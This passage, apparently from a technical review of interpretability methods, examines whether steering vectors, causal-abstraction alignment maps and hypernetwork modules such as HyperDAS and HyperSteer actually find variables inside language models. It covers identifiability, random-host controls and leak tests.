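One way to get a single answer is to add a rule for choosing among the solutions, most commonly a penalty on length. In the toy host, this penalty gives (0.89, −0.22, 0.22), which has no null-space component. There is a case for treating this vector as the real finding, because it is the part that all the equivalent vectors share. But it describes what the later layers respond to, which need not match the direction in which the earlier layers write the concept.

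Choosing the sparsest solution, the one with the fewest nonzero numbers, also gives a unique answer in the toy host. That answer is (1, 0, 0), because every other solution changes at least two numbers. So two reasonable rules select different vectors. Which vector is closer to the truth depends on whether the host uses few numbers for each concept, and we can't tell that from the steering's success.

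In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) applied the sparse rule to real models. Their method searches the outputs of all the attention heads for a small set of neurons to adjust and finds how much to adjust each one. With 64 neurons adjusted, fewer than 0.1% of those available, three models reached average accuracies of 0.86 to 0.98 on tasks such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt.

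Running the search repeatedly would show whether it picks the same neurons each time. Ernst and colleagues ran it ten times per task from different starting values to escape poor solutions, but they don't report how much the ten sets overlap. With 64 neurons or more, the method also found effective interventions when restricted to a single layer, whereas the unrestricted version spread its neurons over many layers. Sparsity therefore did not make the solution unique at that size. With smaller sets, the single-layer version did clearly worse, which suggests that fewer alternatives work as the limit gets tighter.

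A separate experiment on Gemma 2 9B shows some sign of consistency. Ernst and colleagues ran the search for several hundred concepts, with 256 neurons each. Among the 150 text concepts that steered well, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so separate searches can evidently produce some of the same neurons. But neurons that help with nearly every concept are poor candidates for representing any particular one. Ernst and colleagues suggest that these neurons support processes common to all text generation. The remaining neurons were more informative, since sets for related concepts tended to overlap more.

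### Testing on more varied inputs

Varied inputs are a better remedy than a rule because they provide new evidence about the host. Suppose that on a second prompt the toy host's Jacobian has the rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The original vector (1, 0, 0) still changes the logits by (2, 0), but the perpendicular vector (0, −2, 2), which had the same effect on the first prompt, now changes them by (0, 0). Only the zero vector is in the Jacobian's null space on both prompts, so two prompts are enough to identify v.

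Venkatesh and Kurapath doubt that this will work in practice. They argue that all prompts may depend on the same few dimensions of the state, in which case the null spaces coincide and more prompts do not help. That is possible, but they did not measure it. A more ordinary obstacle may be the number of prompts. If each prompt yields one score, determining a vector of 4,096 numbers takes at least 4,096 prompts with linearly independent gradients, and most steering experiments use a few hundred at most. Recording the full logits would provide far more constraints per prompt.

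It also helps to test the candidate vectors on prompts where their effects differ. If two runs produce different vectors that both turn "France" into "Japan", a researcher can search for a prompt on which only one of them still works, such as a question about currency or language. A vector that keeps working across many such prompts is more likely to be the host's representation than one that only scored well on its own test set.

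### Settling for a subspace

Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless because it affects only a quantity that nobody needs. A subspace interchange adds PPᵀ(s − h), where the columns of P are the learned directions. If Q is any rotation within the subspace, then (PQ)(PQ)ᵀ = PQQᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ, so replacing P with PQ gives the same intervention. Experiments of this kind can therefore identify at most the subspace that the columns of P span, not the individual columns, however much data they use.

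Repeated runs seem to follow this pattern. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) learns sparse sets of directions from a model's states, with five seeds for each of seven model families. The subspaces from different seeds had similarities of 0.81 to 0.89, while the best-matching individual directions had average cosines of only 0.66 to 0.77. All five runs began from the same initial subspace, so independent runs might agree less. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits steering vectors into component concepts. With a new seed, it found the same broad families of concepts, such as disease and treatment in a medical dataset, but not the same number of vectors or level of detail.

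*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves a theorem about how much can change inside a subspace before a causal claim about it fails. The theorem assumes that the numbers in a learned representation fall into separate blocks, and that each concept depends on one block. Every causal account built on those blocks survives if one transforms the numbers within each block in any invertible way and then rearranges them, as long as one keeps track of which numbers belong to which concept. Any transformation that mixes the blocks destroys at least one such account, though a particular one may survive.

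Their example of harmful mixing uses two bits, x₁ and x₂, each standing for one concept. Suppose a different training run learns y₁ and y₂ instead, where y₂ = x₂, and y₁ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they are the same. No information is lost, since comparing y₁ with y₂ recovers x₁. But setting x₁ to 0 now requires copying y₂ into y₁, so the intervention depends on the other concept's current value. A researcher who set y₁ to a constant would make x₁ depend on x₂, and would find no variable that represents only the first concept.

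The theorem therefore supports a weaker claim than unique representation, namely that the host represents the concept in this block, with no privileged direction inside it. Zaghw and colleagues tested this on small autoencoders, networks that compress artificial data and reconstruct it. They changed one concept in a reference network, translated the edit block by block into four independently trained networks, and compared the outputs with the correct ones. The normalised error was at most 0.012, not much above the 0.008 for reconstruction alone. They excluded six other networks that did not reconstruct the data well enough.

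In that experiment, unlike in a language model, the architecture matched the process that generated the data, and labelled examples showed which block went with which concept. The theorem also assumes that the correct blocks are known and provides no way to find them. Some results do guarantee identification. For example, Zaghw and colleagues cite sparse shift autoencoders, which can identify single steering directions up to their order and scale if certain assumptions about the data hold. Researchers who find a subspace in a language model by search would first have to show that it doesn't mix several concepts, and a high success rate on one concept is not enough to show that.

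## When the module is powerful enough to fit any model

A subspace interchange copies only what lies along certain straight directions in the host's state. If the host holds a variable in a more complicated form, a more flexible module might find it. But a flexible enough module can make almost any network look as if it runs any algorithm, so we can no longer assume that the module did not supply the computation.

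### Alignment maps and causal abstraction

An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns the host's state into an equally long list of new numbers, which serve as candidate variables. To intervene, we apply φ to the base state h and the source state s, replace some of the numbers in φ(h) with those in φ(s), and apply the inverse function φ⁻¹ to turn the mixed list back into a state. If φ is a rotation, this is the interchange that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns. If φ leaves the state unchanged, the procedure copies the values of individual neurons from s into h.

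Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions always have matching results. For example, if setting the country variable to "Japan" makes the algorithm print "Japan", the corresponding change to the network's state must make the network print "Japan" too, whatever the base and source.

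Researchers often treat a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as proof that a network meets this standard. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS, defines IIA and adds that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". That reading depends on DAS searching only among rotations, a restriction that is easy to overlook. Causal abstraction itself allows φ to be any invertible function.

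### Why every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions. The result covers interventions that copy values computed from real inputs, as an interchange does.

1. Countable inputs: one could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
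2. Injective layers: different inputs always lead to different states, so no layer loses any information about the input.
3. Surjective layers: at every layer, each possible answer has some state that makes the network give it.
4. Matching order: the network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
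5. A network that solves the task: without intervention, it gives the right answers.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1, if its arithmetic is exact. The third can fail for a few tokens in a large vocabulary, but this seems rare.

The proof uses a φ for which each number in φ(h) alone identifies the whole state, and with it the input. Such a φ exists because the network reaches only countably many states at a layer on ordinary inputs, while there are uncountably many real numbers to label them with.

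Suppose states have two numbers, and φ turns the state for the Paris prompt into (0.1, 0.1) and the state for the Tokyo prompt into (0.2, 0.2). Copying the first number from Tokyo to Paris gives (0.2, 0.1). No prompt has this pair, so we can still choose which state φ⁻¹ returns for it. The two numbers identify both prompts, so we know the algorithm would output "Japan" after the interchange. By the third condition, some state makes the network output "Japan", and because networks are continuous, so does every state in a region around it. We pick an unused state from that region. There are only countably many mixtures to place and uncountably many states in each region, so each mixture can have its own state and φ stays invertible.

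The proof doesn't depend on how the network works out a city's country, so a different algorithm whose variable holds the continent would fit just as well. Under that algorithm, copying the variable should leave the answer to a question about the country unchanged, so we would map (0.2, 0.1) to a state that makes the network output "France". The map amounts to the lookup table from earlier, with an entry for every mixture of prompts.

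The fifth condition is there because φ⁻¹ undoes φ when nothing has changed in between, so without an interchange the network gives its own answer, whatever the map. But IIA counts only runs with an interchange, so a network that cannot do the task at all may still score high.

### Maps trained on real and random networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent may not find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues returned to the small equality network, which judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. They compared three kinds of map. The first was the identity, with a search for the best neurons to swap. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that such swaps assume a variable sits in a particular set of neurons. The second was a rotation, and the third was a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a non-linear network whose computation can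 run backwards exactly.

The identity map generally did worst. With the rotation, IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With the RevNet, it was close to perfect in every layer. The rotation's low score therefore does not mean that the information is missing from the third layer. But the network may no longer hold the two equalities there, because the RevNet could have recomputed them from whatever the state retains about the objects.

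Results on untrained networks show that this can happen. An equality network with random weights has learned nothing about equality, yet the most complex RevNet reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The test inputs were new random vectors, so memorising pairs would not have helped. The RevNet must have learned to compare the objects itself, which makes it more like the calculator described earlier than the lookup table in the proof. It can run forwards to work out from the source state whether the first two objects are equal, then backwards to write a state that makes the network give the corresponding answer.

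The results for language models were even more striking. In the indirect object identification task, the model is given a text that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, recording whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. RevNets reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

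Sutter and colleagues also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task. These models scored lower than the same models with random weights. They suggest that small models' states become too alike late in training for the map to extract the information it needs.

The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to decide whether (A and B) or (B and C) is true, where A, B and C are each the claim that two objects are equal. Two algorithms always give the same answer to this task. One first computes "A and B" and "B and C", while the other first computes B and "A or C". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's. They then froze both networks and searched for each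 algorithm in each network.

With rotations, the right algorithm scored essentially 100% in that layer in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first and 65% in the second. With the more powerful RevNets, the gap almost disappeared in the first network and both algorithms scored 100% in the second, which made it harder to tell which algorithm the network had learned.

### An algorithm that did not fit

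Even a powerful map can fail to fit an algorithm. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores the first object and does all the comparing later. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including the RevNet.

They looked for the reason in two ways. First, they measured IIA on the training data, where overfitting should raise it. IIA never exceeded 55% with the usual 1,280,000 training interventions, but it passed 99% with only 1,000. This suggests that the RevNet lacked the capacity to memorise the larger set.

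Second, they checked whether the trained network still distinguishes all its inputs. Among 1,280,000 inputs, no two had the same state, so the first object's identity could still be recovered in principle. But training had nearly erased the details that do not affect the answer, moving inputs that agreed on both equalities very close together. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest pair that differed in at least one equality. The ratio between these distances was about 45, up from roughly 2 in the raw inputs.

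The failure is evidence about the host, since a map of limited capacity can recover only what the host keeps reasonably distinct. It is weaker evidence against the algorithm, because a larger RevNet might have succeeded.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues argue that these results leave researchers with a dilemma. Its premises are:

1. Some networks hold variables in a non-linear form.
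2. A search restricted to linear maps may miss such variables.
3. An unrestricted search will find any algorithm in any network.
4. No principled rule says how much flexibility to allow in between.

The first premise is true of some small networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence in the vector's length, so several symbols could share one line. The premise is more doubtful for pretrained language models, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which such a model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

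Sutter and colleagues point to the circle in which language models arrange days of the week and the helix in which they arrange numbers. But a circle lies in a plane, so interchanging a two-dimensional subspace can copy a day's whole position on the circle. Features like these need more than one direction, but not necessarily a non-linear map.

The second premise follows almost by definition, but it is hard to tell when it applies. The failed search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic could be an example. That search used a rotation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports scores of only 3.1% and 9.4% even on the problems used to choose among training runs, so poor generalisation was not the main problem. The carry may have a form that no rotation can isolate. Success with a RevNet would not confirm this, because a RevNet could succeed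 even if the model has no separate carry.

The third premise is the theorem, and most objections concern what the theorem leaves out. The fourth premise is the weakest, because at least partial rules exist.

### Existence is not enough

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to an old argument in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states is allowed, then ordinary objects implement practically any program. The usual response was to require the mapping to preserve cause and effect, not just the order of events. Causal abstraction already requires this, so the theorem is a stronger version of the argument.

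Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion in a minimal sense. A network does implement every algorithm for which such a map exists, because the map gives perfect control over the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is explanatory. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untested inputs, and a "gerrymandered" map, contrived to fit one set of cases, is unlikely to. They cite a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues as a positive example. In that paper, variables found with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices that switches from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

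They also stress how hard the maps are to find, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn them. That is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. RevNets learned maps for the other algorithms, including on random hosts.

Those maps also generalised, at least to new inputs of the same kind. A generalisation test is therefore useful only if the new inputs differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the RevNet no longer worked on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter Pythia. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100%, and a rotation did reasonably well.

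This is the best evidence in the paper that maps can distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that has not. But the test is not a general solution, because a RevNet that had learned to detect any repeated name would also have passed it on a random host.

### Judging a map by its complexity

Another partial rule is to check how complex a map must be before it works. Sutter and colleagues tracked this through the training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which starts to learn the task at around step 3,000. A RevNet with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint. RevNets with one or two layers reached that score only later in training, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. Simpler maps also improved as the equality network trained.

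The natural interpretation is that the host gradually takes over work that the map had to do at first. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive and are inclined to count it in favour of linear representations, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Researchers who use probes had a similar debate about how complex a probe should be and never settled it.

One difficulty is that complexity has no obvious unit. A map can have more layers, wider layers or more training data, and there is no standard way to convert one into another. Another option is to limit a different property. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Such a limit would prevent a map from succeeding by magnifying tiny differences between states, such as the gaps of 0.0003 in the equality network. It would also exclude a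 variable that the host actually stores in small differences and amplifies later.

One can compare the complexity of modules without an absolute scale. If a rotation works on the trained host but only an eight-layer RevNet works on a random one, then training has made the variable easier to reach.

### The random-host control

The researcher trains the same kind of module on a copy of the host with random weights, using the same data and budget, and compares the scores. This comparison is useful for any intervention module, not only for alignment maps.

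If the module does equally well on both, its score is not evidence of anything the host learned. For this reason, the RevNet's 100% on the trained 410-million-parameter Pythia is uninformative, at least when the names overlap. But the trained model may still have the variable. It solves the task, and may well do so by keeping track of who is giving what to whom.

If the module succeeds only on the trained host, it depends on something the host learned. The control does not show what that is, because training changes much more than the algorithm in question. For example, training may make names easier to tell apart, and it teaches the later layers to turn states into sensible answers. Either change could help a module that still performs the crucial step itself.

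A low score on the random host can also result from how the module was trained. On small random Pythia models, the RevNet's loss barely changed for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly, so a shorter run would have suggested that no map could be found. This can also happen on trained hosts. In one of five further training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the model learned the task, but even a RevNet failed to align it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they hadn't tuned the RevNet's training well enough.

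A checkpoint from just before the host learns the task is a stricter control than random weights, because it already has much of the host's general knowledge of language. The eight-layer RevNet fails this control, scoring nearly 100% on Pythia before step 3,000. The rotation does better, since its score rose roughly with the host's ability. But its score sometimes exceeded the host's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even a rotation may learn some of the task.

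*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports spurious features found with linear maps. Neither control would expose them, because they use directions that may exist only in a trained host.

### Modules that can only scale

Instead of testing afterwards whether a module did too much, one can build a module that is able to do very little. Activation scaling, from Stoehr and colleagues, multiplies the host's own vectors by learned numbers:

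h′ = (1 + βα)h

Here α is one trained number for each site, and β sets the strength and sign of the whole intervention. The module can lengthen or shorten a vector, or reverse it if the factor is negative, but it cannot add a direction that the host did not compute there. Scaling the outputs of several components can change the direction of their sum, but only by reweighting the host's own vectors. For a 19-token prompt on the 48 layers of GPT2-XL, this takes 912 trained numbers, while a separate steering vector at each site would take 1,459,200.

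In one task, the prompt is a false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The intervention should make "Berlin" more likely than "Paris" when β = 1, and "Paris" more likely than "Berlin" when β = −1. The training objective rewards both effects. It also penalises changes to the probabilities of all tokens, and large values of α so that most of them stay near zero.

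These numbers are the same for every prompt, like the vector that made a model answer in Chinese, so they cannot contain the capitals. But the module does get outside help from the prompts, which all follow one template. The false capital is always in the same position, so the module can learn to reduce that position's influence without any sign from the host that the statement is false.

When Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors' directions differed between runs, but the changes in their lengths during training were more consistent. These length changes highlighted similar token positions to activation scaling.

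The restriction reduces performance, as the table shows for GPT2-Small on the capitals task. A score of 0 means the intended answer always came out ahead, and a negative score is the average shortfall in logits, summed over both directions.

| Module | Training prompts | New prompts | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation scaling | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
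| Scaling that depends on the state | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

Steering vectors worked far better on prompts like those in training. All three modules did badly when the template changed. This suggests they may have relied on fixed positions, although Stoehr and colleagues think much of the steering happens at the last token.

When a module restricted to scaling succeeds, the result is stronger evidence that the ability was already in the host, because the module could have contributed less. The host may still have the ability if the module fails, since drawing it out may take more than scaling.

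The last row of the table shows how much a small relaxation helps. Instead of using a fixed α, the module computes it from the direction of the host's vector at each position, which lets it handle prompts of different lengths and nearly match steering vectors on new prompts. But Stoehr and colleagues describe this as learning probes that pick out the relevant vectors, so the module is now doing part of the task itself.

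## Shortcuts taken by hypernetworks and other input-dependent modules

A steering vector that is the same for every question, like the one that made a model reason in Chinese, cannot contain the answers. A hypernetwork, or any other module that receives the question, can work out the desired answer itself and use the host model only to output it. The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues could do much the same on hosts with random weights.

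### What information reaches the module

Four facts determine the label for an interchange between two cities: the base city, the attribute the base prompt asks about, the source city, and the target attribute, which the interchange should move. A module that receives all four, and has learned some geography, can compute every label without the host. If it receives only the target attribute, the rest of the information needed for a correct answer must come from the host's states. A module that receives the target attribute and both cities, but not the attribute the base prompt asks about, can work out "France" but not whether the host should output it.

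A single input vector can make a frozen host model output a long, specific text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector in front of a text and optimised it until a frozen language model could reproduce the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, with at least 99% of the tokens correct. The model's ability to predict English accounts for part of this, but the method also worked for up to 792 tokens of random words. Kuratov and colleagues optimised a new vector for each text, and a hypernetwork that has to produce its vector in one pass may be able to encode far less. But it needs to encode very little to pass on an answer such as the name of a country, which is only a token or two.

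A module restricted to interchanges, which only copy values from the host, can still encode the answer if it chooses the direction of the interchange separately for each pair of inputs. Suppose the base state is h = (0, 0) and the source state is s = (2, 0). An interchange along a unit vector p adds p(p·(s − h)) to h. The new state is (1, 1) if p = (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1) if p = (1, −1)/√2. By choosing between these directions, the module can set the second number to 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", although that number was 0 in both runs of the host. Ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS) can't do this because it uses the same p for every pair, so p cannot depend on the answer.

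### Answers hidden in a mask

Researchers had already encountered this problem in modules that explain a prediction by selecting part of the input. A selector network receives a whole image and picks a few pixels, and a predictor network classifies the image from those pixels alone. High accuracy is supposed to show that the selector found the pixels that matter.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested several such methods on handwritten digits. One of them, L2X, trains the selector and predictor together, and reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits. The selector had classified the image itself and encoded the digit in the position of the pixel it picked, and the predictor had learned to decode it. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favours this kind of encoding when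 the input determines the label, the loss penalises each selected feature, and there are at least as many features as classes (here, 784 pixels and ten digits).

To expose the code, they trained a separate predictor on random masks, which kept each pixel with probability one half regardless of the image, so the predictor could not learn the code. Its accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. The existing check, retraining a predictor on the selector's own masks, would have missed the problem because the new predictor could learn the code too. They fixed the problem by training the selector against a predictor that learns only from random masks. Accuracy was then 93.8%, and 86.7% when measured with the separate predictor.

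Because the host is frozen, it cannot learn a new code together with the module, which avoids the worst version of this problem. The module can still learn codes the host already responds to, and Kuratov and colleagues' vectors suggest there are many.

### How HyperDAS chooses an interchange

The best-studied case is HyperDAS, a hypernetwork that finds interchanges on the *RAVEL* benchmark of Huang and colleagues. *RAVEL* covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations) and 23 attributes, such as a city's country or a laureate's birth year. Each method gets two scores for each attribute. Cause is the share of interchanges that change the answer to the source's value when the prompt is about the target attribute. Iso is the share that leave the answer unchanged when the prompt is about something else. The overall score, Disentangle, is the average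 of the two, so a module that does nothing scores 50.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, used Llama 3 8B as the host. In their running example the base prompt is "Vienna is in", the source prompt is "I love Paris", and a written instruction names the target, "the country of a city". The host should answer "France". HyperDAS works in four steps:

1. **Reading the instruction.** A transformer with eight blocks processes the instruction. In each block, cross-attention also draws in information from the host's states on the base prompt and on the source prompt, at every layer. The result is a single vector e.
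2. **Choosing tokens.** For every pair of one base token and one source token, the module combines their states at the chosen layer and compares the result with e. This gives the pair a weight between 0 and 1. There is also an option to leave the base token unchanged. In the example, the highest weight goes to "nna", the end of "Vienna", paired with "Paris".
3. **Choosing a subspace.** The module has one trained set of 128 perpendicular directions, out of the state's 4,096 dimensions. A small network turns e into a vector v, and the module then reflects the directions with the matrix H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), known as a Householder transformation. A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the directions stay perpendicular.
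4. **Making the interchange.** The module performs a DAS interchange in this subspace at the chosen tokens.

With a separate module for each type of entity, HyperDAS scored 84.7, while the baseline, multi-task DAS, scored 76.0. Multi-task DAS is the version of DAS that also penalises side effects, and it always intervenes at the last token of the entity's name. Most of the gain came from cities and verbs. On Nobel laureates and occupations, HyperDAS had slightly lower Cause scores than the baseline and did better overall only because it had fewer side effects.

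Sun and colleagues found that v forms a separate cluster for each attribute, and suggest that the host keeps different attributes in different subspaces. But a single reflection leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged, so it preserves at least 127 of a subspace's 128 dimensions. The subspaces for country and latitude must therefore share at least 126 dimensions. Either these attributes can be separated using only one or two dimensions, or much of the separation comes from the choice of tokens and from changes in v between prompt pairs.

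### Three shortcuts and their repairs

Sun and colleagues knew that a powerful module may add information to the host instead of finding it there, and they describe several ways HyperDAS did so.

The simplest shortcut was to do nothing when the instruction and the base prompt named different attributes. For example, if the instruction names latitude but the base prompt asks for Vienna's country, the right answer is still "Austria". An early version of HyperDAS could read the base prompt's attribute from the host's states, so it learned to intervene only when that attribute matched the instruction. Such a module could copy everything about Paris whenever it intervened and get perfect scores without separating country from latitude. To fix this, Sun and colleagues hid the base prompt from the module, starting at the first mention of the attribute.

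The mask may not hide everything, because the wording before the attribute can hint at it. Training a classifier to guess the attribute from the visible part would test this. An experiment by Sun and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. They removed the cross-attention to the host, so that the choice of subspace depended only on the instruction, though the choice of tokens still used the host's states. On cities, Cause fell only slightly, from 70.8 to 68.2, which suggests that it depends little on such hints. Iso fell more, from 93.9 to 83.9. This could be because the best subspace varies between prompts, or because the full module was still using hints about the question.

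Another shortcut came from the fractional weights that the module uses to choose tokens during training. They let it write a mixture of source states into many base tokens at once. In one comparison on occupations, three versions of HyperDAS all scored about 94% with fractional weights, but only one made interpretable choices. Of the other two, the version without any restriction copied the last token of the source entity into most of the base prompt, and the one with too strong a restriction blended all the states together, which Sun and colleagues describe as closer to steering or editing the model.

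To fix this, they add a sparsity loss, phased in during the second half of training, that penalises any source token whose weights add up to more than 1. At test time, they round the weights so that each base token pairs with at most one source token and vice versa. Both faulty versions fail with rounded weights, although their scores with fractional weights did not reveal the problem. The final HyperDAS still changes several tokens in 53% of cases.

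HyperDAS's remaining shortcut was to read from one token and write to another. For cities with three-token names, it took the source value from the last token at least 95% of the time but usually wrote it to the second-last token of the base city. If the module had found where the host stores the attribute, it should read and write at the same place. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a symmetric version, randomly swapping the roles of the base and source states when scoring pairs. This version both read from and wrote to the last token.

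Symmetry lowered the average score from 84.7 to 76.9, barely above the baseline. Nearly all of the loss was on verbs, where the overall score fell from about 96 to 63. The symmetric version did slightly better than the asymmetric one on cities and physical objects, so asymmetry was not the source of HyperDAS's advantage there.

When Sun and colleagues trained a single module on all five types of entity, the asymmetric version scored 80.7 and the symmetric version only 54.8. The symmetric one had Cause scores between 2.0 and 21.6 and Iso scores of about 98, so it had mostly learned to do nothing. This may be a failure of training, and it isn't evidence that the host lacks a common location for the attributes.

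None of these fixes prevents the module from learning facts about the entities. *RAVEL* has one split with new entities and another with new prompts. Sun and colleagues tested on new prompts, and all 3,374 cities in their test set had also appeared in training. A test on new cities would show whether HyperDAS depends on having learned the attributes of the cities in its training set.

### Writing to punctuation

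HyperDAS also wrote to some odd locations. Some *RAVEL* prompts are in JSON, a data format that uses punctuation to mark off field names and values. In the middle layers, HyperDAS wrote to the city's name. At layer 29 of 32, it often wrote to JSON punctuation instead, such as an opening brace. Sun and colleagues note that nobody had known such tokens to store attributes.

HyperDAS showed that inserting a city's attribute at a punctuation mark affects the host, but not that punctuation holds the attribute on an ordinary input. A model may well gather information about a city at a later comma or quotation mark, so HyperDAS could have discovered where the host stores the attribute. But it took the source value from the city's name at every layer tested, including layer 29.

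Some tokens cannot store the relevant information. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so an opening brace that comes before the city's name cannot contain anything about that city. The marker at the start of the text, which HyperDAS sometimes chose in early layers, cannot either, because its state is the same for every prompt. The module's choice of these tokens therefore doesn't show where the model stores knowledge, though it may still show which tokens the later layers attend to.

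Whole-state patching would help show whether punctuation after the name carries information about the city. If copying the state of a comma from the Tokyo prompt to the same comma in the Paris prompt changes the answer, the comma carries that information.

### What HyperSteer's variants receive

Sun and colleagues next built HyperSteer, which turns instructions into steering vectors. It has three variants, which take different inputs but all act at layer 20. The table gives their *AxBench* scores, along with scores for putting the instruction in the host's prompt instead.

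| Method | What the hypernetwork receives | Gemma 2 2B, seen instructions | Gemma 2 2B, unseen instructions | Gemma 2 9B, unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | Instruction | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| In-context learning | Instruction and the user's prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| Cross-attention | Instruction and the host's states on the prompt | 0.742 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | – | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.091 |

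Scores rise as the module receives more information, but the module's success becomes weaker evidence about the host. The no-context variant uses the same vector for all user prompts, so it can contribute no more to a particular answer than an ordinary steering vector can. The other two variants can tailor the vector to the prompt and may determine part of the response themselves. They are large enough to do so, since the cross-attention hypernetwork has 99.8% as many parameters as the 2-billion-parameter host.

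The hypernetwork does better with cross-attention to the host's states than with the plain text, possibly because receiving the states saves it computation. The host computes those states from the same prompt, and the hypernetwork started as a copy of the host, so it could compute something similar itself. Its better performance therefore does not show that the host's states contain something special.

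Because it succeeds on unseen instructions, the hypernetwork must have learned a general way to turn descriptions into vectors that work, rather than storing a vector for each instruction. The score rose steadily as Sun and colleagues trained on more instructions, up to about 16,000. But a new instruction such as "references to Java interfaces" is not really new to a network that started as a language model. The generalisation may come from the hypernetwork's own understanding of the instruction, so it is not evidence that the host has a ready-made direction for every description. However, most of the skill apparently came from the steering data, since in a small test with ten unseen concepts, a hypernetwork with random starting weights scored 0.582, compared with 0.623 for one that started as a copy of the host.

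Prompting is better evidence here of what the host model could already do. The model follows many of these instructions when prompted, and it follows unseen instructions better with prompting than with any HyperSteer variant.

A more recent module, FLAS, does beat prompting. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that it scored 1.015 on unseen instructions with Gemma 2 2B, with less than a twenty-sixth as many parameters as HyperSteer. FLAS moves each state in three steps and recomputes the direction after every step. The resulting paths are curved, and Jin and colleagues suggest that earlier hypotheses about the geometry of the host's states may be incomplete.

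The curves are poor evidence for this, because the host's later layers receive only the final state. A straight path to the same point would have the same effect. A one-step version of FLAS did score lower, at 0.837, but each step runs the module again, so additional steps also give it more computation.

### Testing for leaks

**Hiding the answer.** The most direct test is to ensure that the module cannot know the answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) applies this test to verbalizers, language models that receive a host's states and answer questions about them in words. A verbalizer does not change the host, but it too may answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues taught a host made-up facts about made-up people, which the verbalizers had never encountered. Both methods they tested scored zero on all six attributes,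 including country and favourite food.

A verbalizer could score zero even if the states contain the facts, because it may not have the vocabulary to report an invented country. Li and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizers on the made-up facts as well, and accuracy rose. However, the verbalizers also gave correct answers when they read the states of a host that had never been trained on those facts. One got 45% of favourite foods right, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and could only have been using facts from its own training.

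**Training the module to answer alone.** One can also train the module to produce the labels without the host, giving it the same inputs and a small output layer of its own. If it does as well as it did with the host, its earlier success is not evidence that the host contributed anything beyond outputting the answer. Li and colleagues ran a version of this test on six fact-retrieval tasks. A Llama verbalizer that read the host's states averaged 64%, and so did the same model when it received only the text. The verbalizer could therefore have managed without the states, but this result doesn't show that it ignored them.

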